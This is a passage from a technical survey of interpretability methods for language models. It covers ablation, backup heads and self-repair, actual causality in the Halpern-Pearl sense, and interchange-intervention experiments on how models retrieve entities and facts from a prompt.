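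One author later wrote of such scores, "I don't really know what those numbers mean," and suggested judging an explanation by what people can do with it, for instance whether it lets them distinguish between different mechanisms a model uses. Another retrospective by an author said the method's main contribution was negative results about interpretability, which led the team to give up that line of work a few months later. A simple account of how a two-layer language model continues repeated text had scored just 35%, and it needed several added pathways to reach 86%.

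Larger language models seem to handle brackets less neatly than the small classifier. *Failure by Interference* examined models with between 124 million and 7 billion parameters and found many heads and neurons that each make their own prediction about the brackets. Some are reliable on a wide range of inputs, while others often promote the wrong token, and the model makes a mistake when the unreliable ones outweigh the reliable ones. This mechanism is closer to a sum with opposing terms than to an OR of two tests, so it is useful to measure how much each component contributed to a particular mistake.

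## Redundant and backup components

Removing one component of a language model can activate another that was inactive during the original run, which undermines the patching tests described so far. Philosophers have long debated the same problem with everyday causes, often using the example of two children throwing rocks at a bottle.

### Two rock-throwers

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) uses an example to explain what ablation misses. Suppose that Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. If the rocks hit at the same moment, the shattering is overdetermined, because either rock would have shattered the bottle on its own. In a case of preemption, Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters the bottle before Billy's equally accurate throw gets there.

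The obvious way to test whether something caused an effect is to ask whether the effect would have happened without it. Lawyers call this the *but-for test*, and ablating a single component applies it to a network. If Suzy and Billy throw rocks that hit a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have shattered it, then neither rock counts as a cause under this test.

The same thing happens when a neuron's activation levels off. Suppose either neuron A₁ or neuron A₂ alone would raise neuron B's activation to 0.95, and together they raise it to 0.99. Ablating either one lowers B's activation by only 0.04, so a researcher could easily conclude that neither matters.

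With preemption, Mueller expects single ablations to find the main component and miss the backup. They miss the backup because it adds nothing to the original run. But they find the main component only to the extent that the backup fails to replace it. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's hits first. If Billy never misses, the bottle would have shattered without Suzy's throw, so her throw also fails the but-for test.

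Testing every combination of components would solve the problem, but there are far too many, so Mueller suggests greedy searches over sets as a compromise. Another remedy needs less computation and extends noising and denoising to inputs that don't come in matched pairs. The researcher ablates a component where it is active, injects a high activation where it is inactive, and keeps the component if either changes the behaviour. Injection would find both rock-throwers, since either rock alone would shatter the bottle.

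More varied inputs also help distinguish components that look redundant. If A₁ responds to geographical terms and A₂ to political ones, they may look interchangeable on a narrow set of questions about countries, but a text about mountains would reveal the difference. Preemption is easier to search for, because a researcher can ablate the components already found and see which others start to matter. To test such methods, Mueller recommends building toy networks with known redundancy.

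One objection is that the rock-throwing stories are all-or-nothing, whereas networks are continuous. If two neurons each add to a logit, ablating either one will have a visible effect. Mueller accepts that continuous measures make partial causes easier to handle, but points out that they don't prevent saturation, as in the 0.04 example. Researchers also tend to set a threshold and discard every component below it, which makes the measurements binary again.

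The components that ablation studies miss aren't necessarily a random sample. If networks store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, these studies will consistently under-report those kinds.

Mueller conceded that, as of 2024, nobody had shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, though there were examples of preemption. When several components push towards the same output, their effects often add up, and ablating them one at a time can then reveal them all.

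### The Halpern-Pearl account of actual causes

The but-for test gives the wrong answer for Suzy, because her rock did break the bottle. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) offers a better test for *actual causes*, the causes of one particular event. For example, "David's smoking caused David's cancer" is a claim about an actual cause, whereas "smoking causes lung cancer" is a general claim. Which computation a network used on one input is also a question about actual causes.

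The account begins with variables and rules. Let ST and BT be 1 if Suzy and Billy throw, SH and BH be 1 if their rocks hit, and BS be 1 if the bottle shatters:

- SH = ST
- BH = BT AND NOT SH
- BS = SH OR BH

In the actual event, ST, BT, SH and BS are all 1, and BH is 0. A set of variable values X is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. X and the outcome both really happened.
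2. The outcome disappears if we change X while holding some set of other variables (possibly none) at the values they actually had.
3. No smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

We test Suzy's throw by changing ST to 0 while holding BH at its actual value of 0. Neither rock hits, so the bottle survives, which means Suzy's throw is a cause. We test Billy's throw by changing BT to 0. Suzy's rock still hits, whatever else we hold fixed, so Billy's throw is not a cause.

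Condition 2 lets us hold other variables only at their actual values. Halpern and Pearl's earlier versions also allowed other values, so we could test whether Suzy's throw was a cause by supposing that Billy never threw. But we could test Billy's throw the same way, by supposing that Suzy never threw, so those versions needed an extra condition to rule Billy out.

When the rocks hit the bottle at the same time, either throw is enough to shatter it (BS = ST OR BT). The bottle survives only if both throws are changed, so the pair of throws is the cause and each throw is *part of a cause*.

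*On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (Dyrkolbotn, 2017) criticizes the definition with an example in which Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose of poison and Julie gives him a whole one. If Julie could have given nothing, changing her dose alone would save Bob, so by condition 3 Jane is not part of the cause. If Julie's only alternative was half a dose, Bob survives only when both doses change, so Jane is part of the cause. Dyrkolbotn sees no reason why Jane's role should depend on what Julie might have done instead.

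Ablation has the same weakness, because the researcher chooses the replacement activation. Setting one component's activation to zero may remove the behaviour, while setting it to an average may remove the behaviour only if a second component changes too. The second component would then count as part of the cause only in the experiment that used the average.

Finding actual causes exactly takes a lot of computation. Each variable can belong to the candidate cause, stay at its actual value or follow its rule, so 28 variables allow 3²⁸, or about 2.3 × 10¹³, arrangements. In *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs*, Strobel, Azeem and Leue (2026) search this space for the causes of predictions made from yes-or-no input features, such as whether a loan applicant has a high income, assuming that the rules connecting the features are known.

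The algorithm flips the features in a candidate cause, leaves the roles of the others undecided, and calculates a range that must contain the network's output. If every output in the range gives the original prediction, the algorithm rules out all the possible roles of the undecided features at once. If every output in the range gives a different prediction, the candidate meets condition 2. Otherwise the algorithm decides the role of one more feature and recalculates the range. With a limit of three minutes per prediction, it found every minimal cause on problems with up to 28 features and finished two-thirds of those with 30. In 68.7% of cases, there was more than one minimal cause.

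This method treats only input features as possible causes, so it doesn't identify causes inside the network, even though the calculation passes through every layer. For example, it might show that high expenses caused a high-risk rating without identifying the computation that connected them. Using the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small as the variables instead would give about 5 × 10⁶⁸ arrangements.

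### Holding the backup at its original activation

Researchers can still apply Halpern's test to a pair of components they already suspect. They ablate the main component while holding the suspected backup at its activation from the original run, just as we held BH at 0. If the output changes, the backup was not supplying the answer in the original run, and this is preemption. If the output stays the same, the second component was already supplying the answer, so the output was overdetermined. If researchers let the backup respond to the ablation, the output would stay the same in both cases.

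Holding every other component at its original activation gives the *direct effect* of the ablation. Letting all later components recompute gives the *total effect*. The gap between them measures the compensation, which Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, call *self-repair*:

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect.

Suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit. If ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

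The gap is a net figure. Some later components may depend on the head's output and do worse without it, which cancels part of the compensation. A gap of zero could therefore mean that no later component reacted, or that opposing reactions cancelled out.

A positive gap can also arise without a backup computation taking over. Suppose an early component adds x to a logit and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7x. Ablating the first component also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x, which is a self-repair of 0.7x. Rushing and Nanda call this *anti-erasure*.

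### Backups in language models

The first examples of backup components came from the Mary-and-John task. Wang and colleagues identified the three main name-mover heads in GPT-2 small partly by testing whether the heads copy names. When the researchers simulated each head attending fully to a name, that name was among the head's top five output tokens over 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Ablating all three name movers revealed eight backup heads.

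*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) measured how backups respond when the main heads are ablated. Ablating the main heads lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. The test for preemption is to repeat the ablation while holding the backups at their original outputs. This lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57, which shows that the backups' reaction had partly compensated for the ablation.

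McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found something similar in a much larger model, a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and ablated one whole attention or MLP layer at a time by replacing its output with outputs from 15 other prompts. They measured how much each later layer directly contributed to the model's preferred token before and after the ablation.

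In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more. McGrath and colleagues called this the Hydra effect, after the mythical creature that grew new heads when one was cut off. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the preferred token's logit, also lowered it less when an attention layer promoting that token was missing. Compensation was strongest in the middle layers, where the two effects together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

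Wang and colleagues suggested that backups come from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. The Chinchilla model was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training sometimes damages components by accident and so favors networks that still work without them, but they did not test this.

Rushing and Nanda moved from whole layers to single heads and from factual prompts to ordinary text. They ablated heads in several model families, using a million tokens for the smaller models, and examined the 2% of tokens where each head had the largest direct effect. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but the amount varied enormously between tokens, from almost none to enough that the correct token's logit ended up higher than before the ablation. Researchers can therefore infer little about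 a particular input from how well a network compensates for a head on average.

Some of the self-repair came from normalisation. Before calculating its logits, a transformer divides the residual stream by a scale factor S, which is proportional to the stream's length. Ablating a head that agrees with the rest of the stream makes the stream shorter. The new factor S′ is then smaller than S, and dividing by it enlarges everything that remains. If no later attention head or MLP reacts, the change in the right token's logit is

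(S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect.

If the original logit is 10, the ratio S/S′ is 1.02 and the lost direct effect is 0.5, the logit changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31. The 2% change of scale offsets 0.19 of the 0.5 loss because it applies to the whole logit.

On average, normalisation restored around 30% of a head's direct effect across many layers. Rushing and Nanda consider this estimate rough, partly because they had to cap extreme values at 0 and 100%. The ablation method also matters. For one head chosen to illustrate the effect, the scale factor shrank on about 91% of the selected tokens when they ablated the head with activations from other text, and on all of them when they used zeros.

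Anti-erasure accounted for another part of the repair, much of it from relatively few neurons. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per MLP layer, the most active repairing neuron restored at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. But which neurons were involved depended on the text. For a head in the small model Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten that repaired the most on more than 16% of the selected tokens.

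### Evidence of overdetermination since 2024

The closest candidates for simultaneous overdetermination are the OR gates that Chen and colleagues found in GPT-2 small. These resemble what Mueller was looking for, but they involve individual connections in a small model, and their labels come from averages over many prompts.

In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026), Vaidyanathan and colleagues re-examined the backup name movers. Only four of the eight behave much like the main name movers, and three of those four turned out not to be backups in the usual sense. Each of the three had about the same effect whether or not the main heads were present, with a difference of at most 0.02. Their effects add to those of the main heads, as Mueller expected of most shared causes.

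Removing the main heads changed how much other heads contributed to the logit difference. The contribution of head 10.2 (layer 10, head 2) rose from 0.05 to 0.31, and that of head 11.2 rose from −0.36 to 0.24. Even the contribution of head 10.7, which normally works against the correct name, rose from −1.25 to 0.27.

The eight "backups" include additive contributors, heads that become more useful and at least one head whose effect reverses. None of these is a clear case of overdetermination, in which two complete computations run at once and each is sufficient for the answer. Growth after an ablation wouldn't prove overdetermination either. If A and B form a strict OR and both are active, ablating B has no effect until A is also ablated. The same is true if B is a dormant backup for A. Researchers still have to hold B at its original activation while ablating A to distinguish the two cases.

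### Does a dormant backup belong in the explanation?

McGrath and colleagues ask which layer is responsible when one supplies the answer and another would have replaced it. They suggest using actual causality to decide. Under Halpern's definition, a completely idle backup is clearly not a cause, just as Billy's throw is not.

Wang and colleagues want a circuit to respond to ablations as the whole network does, which requires including the backup components. *Conditional Co-Ablation* goes further and argues that a causal explanation of a self-repairing model has to describe how responsibility shifts when part of a circuit fails.

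Ablation can put a network into a state that no input would produce. Rushing and Nanda at first assumed that self-repair served a purpose in models. After finding that normalisation contributes to it, they warned that many examples of self-repair may be side effects of ablation. We would learn little from such a "backup" about how the network works on real text.

However, Rushing and Nanda saw the backup name movers copying names in more general text, with nothing ablated. The heads also started copying names when the researchers gave them the residual stream that the main name movers read. To explain this, they hypothesize that several heads can do the job, and that the output of the earliest one to act signals to the others that the job is done. They also note that some kinds of head, including previous-token and induction heads, don't seem to have replacements.

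The backups therefore belong in an explanation of what the network contains, but an explanation of one run should include only the heads that contributed to it. In GPT-2 small, those heads include backups as well as the three main heads, since the eight backups together contributed 0.57 before any ablation.

### Finding the backups of a known circuit

*Conditional Co-Ablation* turns the search for backups into an algorithm, CoAx. The researcher supplies a main set S, such as the three name movers, and CoAx looks for components that matter more once S is gone. For each candidate u, it calculates

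score(u) = E(effect of ablating u with S already ablated) − E(effect of ablating u alone).

E measures how much the model's logits change. It is the variance of the change over the vocabulary, weighted by each token's original probability and averaged over prompts. Shifting every logit equally counts as zero change because the probabilities stay the same.

Irrelevant heads, which have little effect in either condition, score about zero, as do heads that are equally important in both. A dormant backup scores highly because it has almost no effect until S is removed. The paper proves that measurements of single components in the intact model cannot always distinguish a perfectly dormant backup from an irrelevant head.

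The comparison takes two evaluations per candidate, plus one each for the intact model and the model without S. GPT-2 small has 141 heads besides the name movers, so testing them all takes 284 evaluations on the chosen prompts and no gradients. The comparison also captures interactions among more than two heads. With three heads in S, a candidate can interact with any one of them, any two, or all three, and the change in its effect is the sum of all seven interactions.

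The first test was to recover Wang and colleagues' eight backups from the 141 candidates. CoAx had a ROC-AUC of 0.941, which is the chance that it ranks a random backup above a random other head. The best method using only the intact model scored 0.665. Ranking heads by the size of their effect after removing S, without subtracting their original effect, scored 0.758. CoAx still ranked some other heads near the top, and its average precision was 0.557, where 1 would mean that all eight backups came first.

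Removing three arbitrary heads doesn't expose these backups. The researchers searched 5,000 random sets of three and picked the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth and in the damage caused by removing them. With those sets as S, the score fell to 0.40, a little worse than chance. Normalisation doesn't explain the result either, because holding the scale factors at their original values raised the score to 0.983.

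They then ablated the name movers while holding CoAx's top eight heads at their original outputs. Holding these heads fixed reduced the logit difference by a further 0.90, compared with 0.27 for eight random heads, though the random result varied a lot. The same test on the eight documented backups gave a reduction of 0.57. The CoAx heads therefore account for much of the repair, and for more of it than the documented backups do.

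Adding the top eight heads to the main circuit also made its response to losing the name movers more like the full model's, narrowing the gap between the two responses from 0.47 to 0.24. Adding heads ranked only by their effect after the removal of S narrowed the gap further, to 0.18, even though holding those heads at their original outputs had almost no effect (0.03). A small gap is therefore not good evidence that researchers have found the right backups.

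The evidence beyond this one task is weaker. The CoAx score correlated positively with the repair each head carried in 11 of 12 tests covering four kinds of head, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. On eight other models, the heads selected with CoAx for completing induction circuits outperformed random heads in every case and the next-strongest induction heads, a more demanding comparison, in five.

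### Searching over sets of components

CoAx requires the main circuit to be known in advance. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) does not, and it uses a technique from actual causality. Vaidyanathan and colleagues noise a set of components M while holding some later components, which they call *witnesses*, at their original activations. In the rock-throwing story, BH is the witness.

Using witnesses reverses which name mover heads appear more important. With everything free to react, noising the backups reduced the logit difference by 0.74, while noising the main heads reduced it by only 0.14. When the researchers averaged over different choices of witnesses, noising the main heads reduced it by 1.16 and noising the backups by 0.60.

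Since nobody knows in advance which components to noise together or which to hold, the underlying score averages over many choices of both. Trying enough random sets would be slow in a large model, so an algorithm called JuntaLearner learns which sets are worth trying:

1. Give every candidate component an adjustable number that controls how often it enters a set. All start equal.
2. Draw several sets of a fixed size, and choose witnesses from the components downstream of each set. The share of witnesses can be anything from none to all.
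3. Noise each set on pairs of prompts and measure the loss in the logit difference.
4. Use gradients to raise the numbers of components whose inclusion increases the loss.
5. Repeat with smaller sets. In GPT-2 small the sizes go from 20 to 10, 6, 3 and 1.

The method noises large sets of components first, because a large set can contain both a component and its backup, and noising it removes both. Noising smaller sets then separates the components that matter from those that were only grouped with them. The final ranking adds up each component's gradients over the whole run, after limiting the influence of any single step.

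Noising heads one at a time takes one run per head for every prompt pair, and Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads. The number of runs JuntaLearner needs depends on the number of steps, sets and prompts, but not on the number of heads. On Llama's slowest task, JuntaLearner took 14 to 16 minutes, while noising each head took 97 minutes. On GPT-2 small and Qwen3-1.7B, which have fewer heads, JuntaLearner was two to eight times slower than noising each head.

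The researchers tested the three models on the Mary-and-John task, subject-verb agreement, two-digit addition, repeating a sequence of words, and remembering which object is in which box. Besides faithfulness, they measured *kill*, the share of task performance lost when they noised the circuit, and *net*, which is kill minus the average damage to the other tasks. They averaged each score over circuit sizes, giving small circuits extra weight.

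| Method | Kill | Faithfulness | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, tuned for each task | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Noising each head separately | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| EAP | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Matryoshka Attribution | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.36 |

Matryoshka Attribution is another recent method that learns its ranking. It noises everything outside a circuit, which favours faithfulness, whereas JuntaLearner noises the circuit itself, which favours kill. The tuned row takes the best of 24 to 76 configurations for each task and measure, so the second row is the fairer comparison. In that row, JuntaLearner is barely better than noising each head separately, which ignores interactions. Its clearest advantages over that method are its speed on the largest model and its higher worst score on net (0.21 against 0.12).

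Training on progressively smaller sets of components improved all three scores (net, kill and faithfulness) on every model, compared with training on single components throughout. Holding all the eligible witnesses lowered every score on GPT-2 small and Llama. On Qwen3, it raised net but lowered kill and faithfulness. The standard settings for all three models use no witnesses.

The measures may be partly responsible because they let every component outside the intervention respond to it. If the network can compensate for the loss of a head, that head will score poorly on kill even if it produced the answer in the original run. Witnesses were meant to identify such heads. A ranking that works well for disabling a behaviour can therefore differ from one that works well for finding its cause.

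## Test inputs on which each alternative predicts a different answer

An ablation tests whether the output stays the same without a component. A researcher can instead write each alternative computation as a causal model, then look for two inputs for which the models all predict different answers after a single patch between them. The network's answer after the patch is evidence for one alternative and against the others, even if all of them normally produce the same output.

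### Interchange interventions

Researchers call the patch in such an experiment an *interchange intervention*. As in other activation patching, the researcher copies activations from the run on one input, the *source input*, into the run on another, the *base input*. The researcher also makes the same swap in the causal model and checks whether the network's output changes as the causal model predicts. The terms "clean" and "corrupted" don't fit these inputs because the network handles both correctly.

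*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains the method with a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. The causal model computes x + y first and then adds z. On the base input (1, 2, 3) it gives 6. If the partial sum x + y instead takes its value from the source input (4, 5, 6), the output becomes 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. To test whether some location in the network holds x + y, the researcher copies the activation at that location from the source run into the base run and checks whether the network outputs 12. The hypothesis passes if the network and the causal model agree on every pair of inputs.

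A single pair can be uninformative, and this one happens to be. The location might hold y + z instead, in which case the patched output would be 1 + 5 + 6, or x + z, which would give 4 + 2 + 6. Both are 12 again, because every number in the source is exactly 3 larger than its counterpart in the base. The source (4, 6, 9) separates the hypotheses:

| The location holds | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (4, 6, 9) |
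|---|---|---|
| x + y | 12 | 13 |
| y + z | 12 | 16 |
| x + z | 12 | 15 |
| x + y + z | 15 | 19 |

A single run on a well-chosen pair of inputs favours one hypothesis over the rest. Testing every pair would also expose the difference between the hypotheses, but it would take more runs. Researchers often report the share of swaps on which the network and the causal model agree, called the *interchange intervention accuracy*.

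### Three ways to look up what Tim loves

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, used this design to study how language models look up something mentioned earlier in a prompt. For example, a prompt lists what Ann, Joe, Pete and Tim love and then asks what Tim loves. Each name with its food is an *entity group*. Earlier studies had concluded that models find the right group by its place in the list, but the good evidence for this came from lists of only two or three groups. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared three alternatives, each written as a causal model with one intermediate variable:

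- The *positional mechanism* stores the place of the group in question (fourth) and retrieves the food in that place.
- The *lexical mechanism* stores the word in the question ("Tim") and retrieves the food from the group that contains it.
- The *reflexive mechanism* stores a pointer to the answer word itself ("tea") and retrieves that word, wherever it stands in the list. If the word isn't in the prompt, the mechanism fails.

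The reason for the reflexive mechanism is that in these models a token can take in information only from earlier tokens. If the question is "Who loves tea?", the answer "Tim" comes before "tea" in its group, so the token "Tim" cannot contain the information that Tim loves tea. Searching for a name labelled "tea" would therefore fail. But the token "tea" can hold a pointer back to "Tim", which the "tea" in the question can then retrieve.

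On an ordinary prompt all three mechanisms lead to the same answer. A careless choice of source input would not separate them either. If the source had the same list and asked about Ann, who comes first and loves ale, then the first place, the name "Ann" and a pointer to "ale" would all lead to "ale". Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore shuffled the list:

| Place | Base input | Source input |
|---|---|---|
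| 1 | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
| 2 | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
| 3 | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
| 4 | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |
| Answer | tea | pie |

They then copied the last token's residual stream vector from the source run into the base run. At the right layer, this vector contains what the network has gathered about the question but not yet the answer, so the network looks up the answer to the question about Ann in the base list. If the network uses position, the vector contains "second place" and the answer is jam, the second food in the base list. If it uses the name, the vector contains "Ann" and the answer is ale, which Ann loves in the base list. If the vector contains a pointer to "pie", the answer is pie, which is also in the base list. If copying the vector has no effect, the answer is still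 tea.

A patch at too early a layer carries nothing about the question, and one at too late a layer carries the finished answer. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, information about the question builds up in layers 16 to 18. Gur-Arieh and colleagues patched each model at the last layer before it retrieves the answer.

### A pointer or a finished answer

Pie is also the correct answer to the source question, so the patch could have produced the output "pie" by copying that answer across, if the network had already worked it out.

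To separate the two explanations, Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the source so that Ann loves cod, a word that does not appear in the base input. The model would say "cod" if the patch copied the answer itself, but a pointer to "cod" would have nothing in the base input to point to. When they patched Gemma 2 2B at the usual layer, it did not answer "cod" and used position instead, because it had no usable pointer.

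Patching one layer later made the model give the word missing from its prompt, so it had not merely been avoiding absent words. Blocking the last token's attention to the answer word in the base prompt disabled the reflexive route at the usual layer but made no difference one layer later. Both results are consistent with a pointer that the network turns into an answer between the two layers.

### How the balance changes along the list

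The experiments covered nine models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with between 2 and 72 billion parameters, and used lists of up to 20 groups. The ten tasks included working out which box an object is in and who played which music on which instrument. All nine models were tested on those two tasks, and Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B were tested on all ten.

When the patch pointed to the first or last place in a list of 20, the output almost always followed the position. In the middle of the list, only about 20% of outputs did. Many of the others matched the lexical or reflexive prediction. The rest matched none of the three predictions but clustered around the place that the patch pointed to, which suggests that the positional signal is blurred in the middle of the list rather than missing. A patch that points to the tenth place also raises the scores of the ninth and eleventh.

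The blurring got worse as the lists got longer. Longer lists also make longer prompts, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues padded the shorter lists with neutral sentences until every prompt was as long as one with 20 groups. The results still depended mainly on the number of groups.

The item that the question asked for determined which of the other two mechanisms compensated. Nine of the tasks have three items per group, as in "John performed rock music on the piano". The reflexive mechanism contributed most when the question asked for the first item, the lexical mechanism contributed most when it asked for the last, and both contributed when it asked for the middle one. We would expect this if tokens can receive information only from earlier tokens, since the first item precedes everything that could identify it.

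In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) reproduced the U-shape in Gemma 2 2B with lists of ten groups. The positional hypothesis held up well for the first three places and the last, but poorly for the six in between.

### A weighted sum of three signals

Gur-Arieh and colleagues then combined the three mechanisms in one causal model, which gives the item in group i the score

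Yᵢ = w_pos · N(i; i_P, σ²) + w_lex[i_L] · 1{i = i_L} + w_ref[i_R] · 1{i = i_R}.

Here i_P, i_L and i_R are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to (2, 1 and 3 in the example with Ann and Tim). N is a bell curve centred on i_P, and its width σ depends on where in the list i_P lies. The expression 1{…} equals 1 if the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The positional term therefore raises the scores of several neighbouring groups, while the lexical and reflexive terms each raise the score of one group. The weights of those two terms also depend on the place they point to.

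With 20 groups there are 20³ = 8,000 combinations of the three places. The researchers made 150 patches for each combination, averaged the resulting probabilities, and fitted the weights to 70% of the combinations. They scored the causal model by its Jensen-Shannon similarity to the language model's probabilities, which is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions with no overlap. These are the scores for Gemma 2 2B on the music task:

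| Version of the causal model | Question about first item | Middle item | Last item |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| All three, position not blurred | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Without positional | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Without lexical | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without reflexive | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Position only, not blurred | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Same probability for every group | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

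Predictions based on the older view, that models retrieve by exact position alone, were slightly worse on average than treating all 20 groups as equally likely. Removing the lexical term made little difference for questions about the first item, as did removing the reflexive term for questions about the last. On a second task, and in Qwen2.5 7B, the full version scored between 0.92 and 0.95.

The 95% agreement that the paper reports is between probability distributions, each averaged over 150 patches, so it doesn't mean that the causal model identifies the right mechanism on 95% of inputs. An average probability of 60% for the lexical prediction could mean that the lexical signal moderately influenced the answer on every prompt or that it fully determined the answer on 60% of them, and the fit would be equally good in both cases.

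To make the prompts more like ordinary text, Gur-Arieh and colleagues put filler between the groups, such as "this is a known fact". Gemma 2 2B behaved much as before when the filler made the prompt about ten times longer. With still more filler, the lexical mechanism weakened and the positional signal became blurrier. At 10,000 tokens of padding, the positional signal had almost disappeared from the first half of the list, except for the first group. The researchers suggest that this may help explain why language models tend to overlook information in the middle of long texts. But they tested only one model on one task, and they deliberately chose filler that gave the model nothing to track, whereas a real document would mention many other people and things.

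### What the winner of a conflict says about an ordinary run

A patched run that ends in "ale" does not show that the network used only one mechanism, because the other two signals were also present and affected the scores. Gur-Arieh and colleagues kept the positional signal at the sixth group and the reflexive signal at the fourteenth while moving the lexical signal along the list. Each signal produced its own peak in the logits. As the lexical peak approached the positional peak, the lexical peak grew and the positional peak shrank. Near the reflexive peak, the lexical peak shrank. When the signals were far apart, they had no visible effect on each other.

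The network comes closer to adding partial contributions from several signals than to switching between them. The formula for the combined causal model fits well without terms for one signal boosting or suppressing another, so simple addition seems to account for most of the average behaviour. The useful finding about a particular prompt is therefore how much weight each signal gets. Nearly all the weight is on position when the question is about the first of 20 groups, but much of it is on the name or the pointer when the question is about the tenth.

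The patched run also differs from the run that the researcher wanted to explain. On the unpatched prompt about Tim, all three signals point to "tea". The patch makes them disagree, and the output shows which one prevails. It doesn't show whether the weaker signals would have been enough to produce "tea" by themselves, so the ordinary answer might still be overdetermined. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues designed inputs on which the positional mechanism agreed with one of the others, the model consistently chose the group that both pointed to.

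Testing whether the lexical signal was necessary on an ordinary run would require removing it while leaving the positional signal unchanged. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) offers a way to attempt this. It identifies separate sets of directions for order and for word identity in the vectors that are compared to determine where attention heads attend, and it changes either set or both.

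### The same test in other networks

The balance between the mechanisms depends on how a network represents position. *Shifting Mechanisms* applied the test to 22 models from eight families, with 29 tasks and 20 groups per prompt. Thirteen of the models apply rotary position embedding (RoPE), a common way of giving attention heads information about word order, identically in every layer. The positional mechanism had the largest share in all thirteen. The other nine models treat position differently from layer to layer, and in all of them the lexical or the reflexive mechanism had the largest share. Excluding outputs that matched none of the three mechanisms, the positional share ranged from 65% in Qwen2.5 72B to 22% in Gemma 4 2B. All the models in the original study apply RoPE identically in every layer.

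These 22 models differ in many other ways, so the paper also compared small models trained alike except for their attention design. In one design, half the layers attend only to nearby tokens, and the rest attend to the whole text without explicit position information. This design cut the ratio of positional to lexical and reflexive outcomes from 0.30 to 0.14. Restricting half the layers to nearby tokens while keeping RoPE in every layer did not lower the ratio.

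The less positional model also behaved differently on unpatched prompts. It was better at returning every value stored under one label (81% against 35%) and worse at picking one label out of four that shared half their words (57% against 85%). This matched the paper's prediction, since retrieval by meaning should suffer more from similar labels. The change in design could also have affected these scores directly, rather than through the change in retrieval mechanism.

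In *Seeing to Generalize*, Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues (2026) used the test to explain why a small transformer did poorly on long lists. They trained it to look up coloured shapes in text descriptions of up to eight shapes. It was always right on lists of up to eight but only 37% accurate on longer ones. The test showed that it relied almost entirely on position, which its correct answers on short lists alone would not have revealed. They then trained it on pictures of the shapes, which have no fixed order to exploit, and afterwards on a mixture of pictures and text. After this training, it relied mainly on the lexical mechanism, and its accuracy on longer text lists rose to 70%.

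A weighting measured on one prompt format may not apply to another. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) reports a similar blurred effect of position in Gemma models when prompts described objects being removed from boxes. The effect was much weaker or absent when the prompt began with two worked examples.

### Recalled facts and facts in the prompt

An earlier approach put the disagreement into the prompt, so it needed no patch. Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, gave models prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model answers "Apple" if it recalls the fact from its training and "Google" if it copies from the prompt. Across 10,000 prompts of this kind, GPT-2 small ranked the copied answer above the recalled one 96% of the time.

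Ortu and colleagues then calculated how much each attention head added to the logits of the two answers. Two late heads, 10.7 and 11.10, supplied about 70% of the total contribution favouring the true answer. Both attended to "Google" and lowered its score but did little to raise the score of "Apple", which suggests that they suppress the false answer rather than recall the true one. (Head 10.7 also lowers the score of the correct name in the Mary sentence.) Multiplying these two heads' attention to the false answer by five raised the share of true answers from 4% to 50%. In Pythia-6.9B, the same change to three heads raised it from 30% to 50%.

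The network can therefore answer "Apple" by suppressing the copied word, without recalling the fact more strongly. A conflict in the prompt shows which answer the network gives, but finding out how it produced that answer required examining the attention heads separately.

Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues repeated the study in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025). For almost half of the GPT-2 prompts, the true fact was not the model's top answer even without the false statement, so "recall" did not clearly predict that answer. After they removed such prompts, the main results held in both models. In Llama 3.1 8B, they found heads that were much less specialised, and boosting the two that most favoured the fact raised the share of true answers only from 15% to 22%. Rephrasing the end of the prompt as a question raised GPT-2 small's share of true answers from 5% to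 50%, about as much as altering its heads had.

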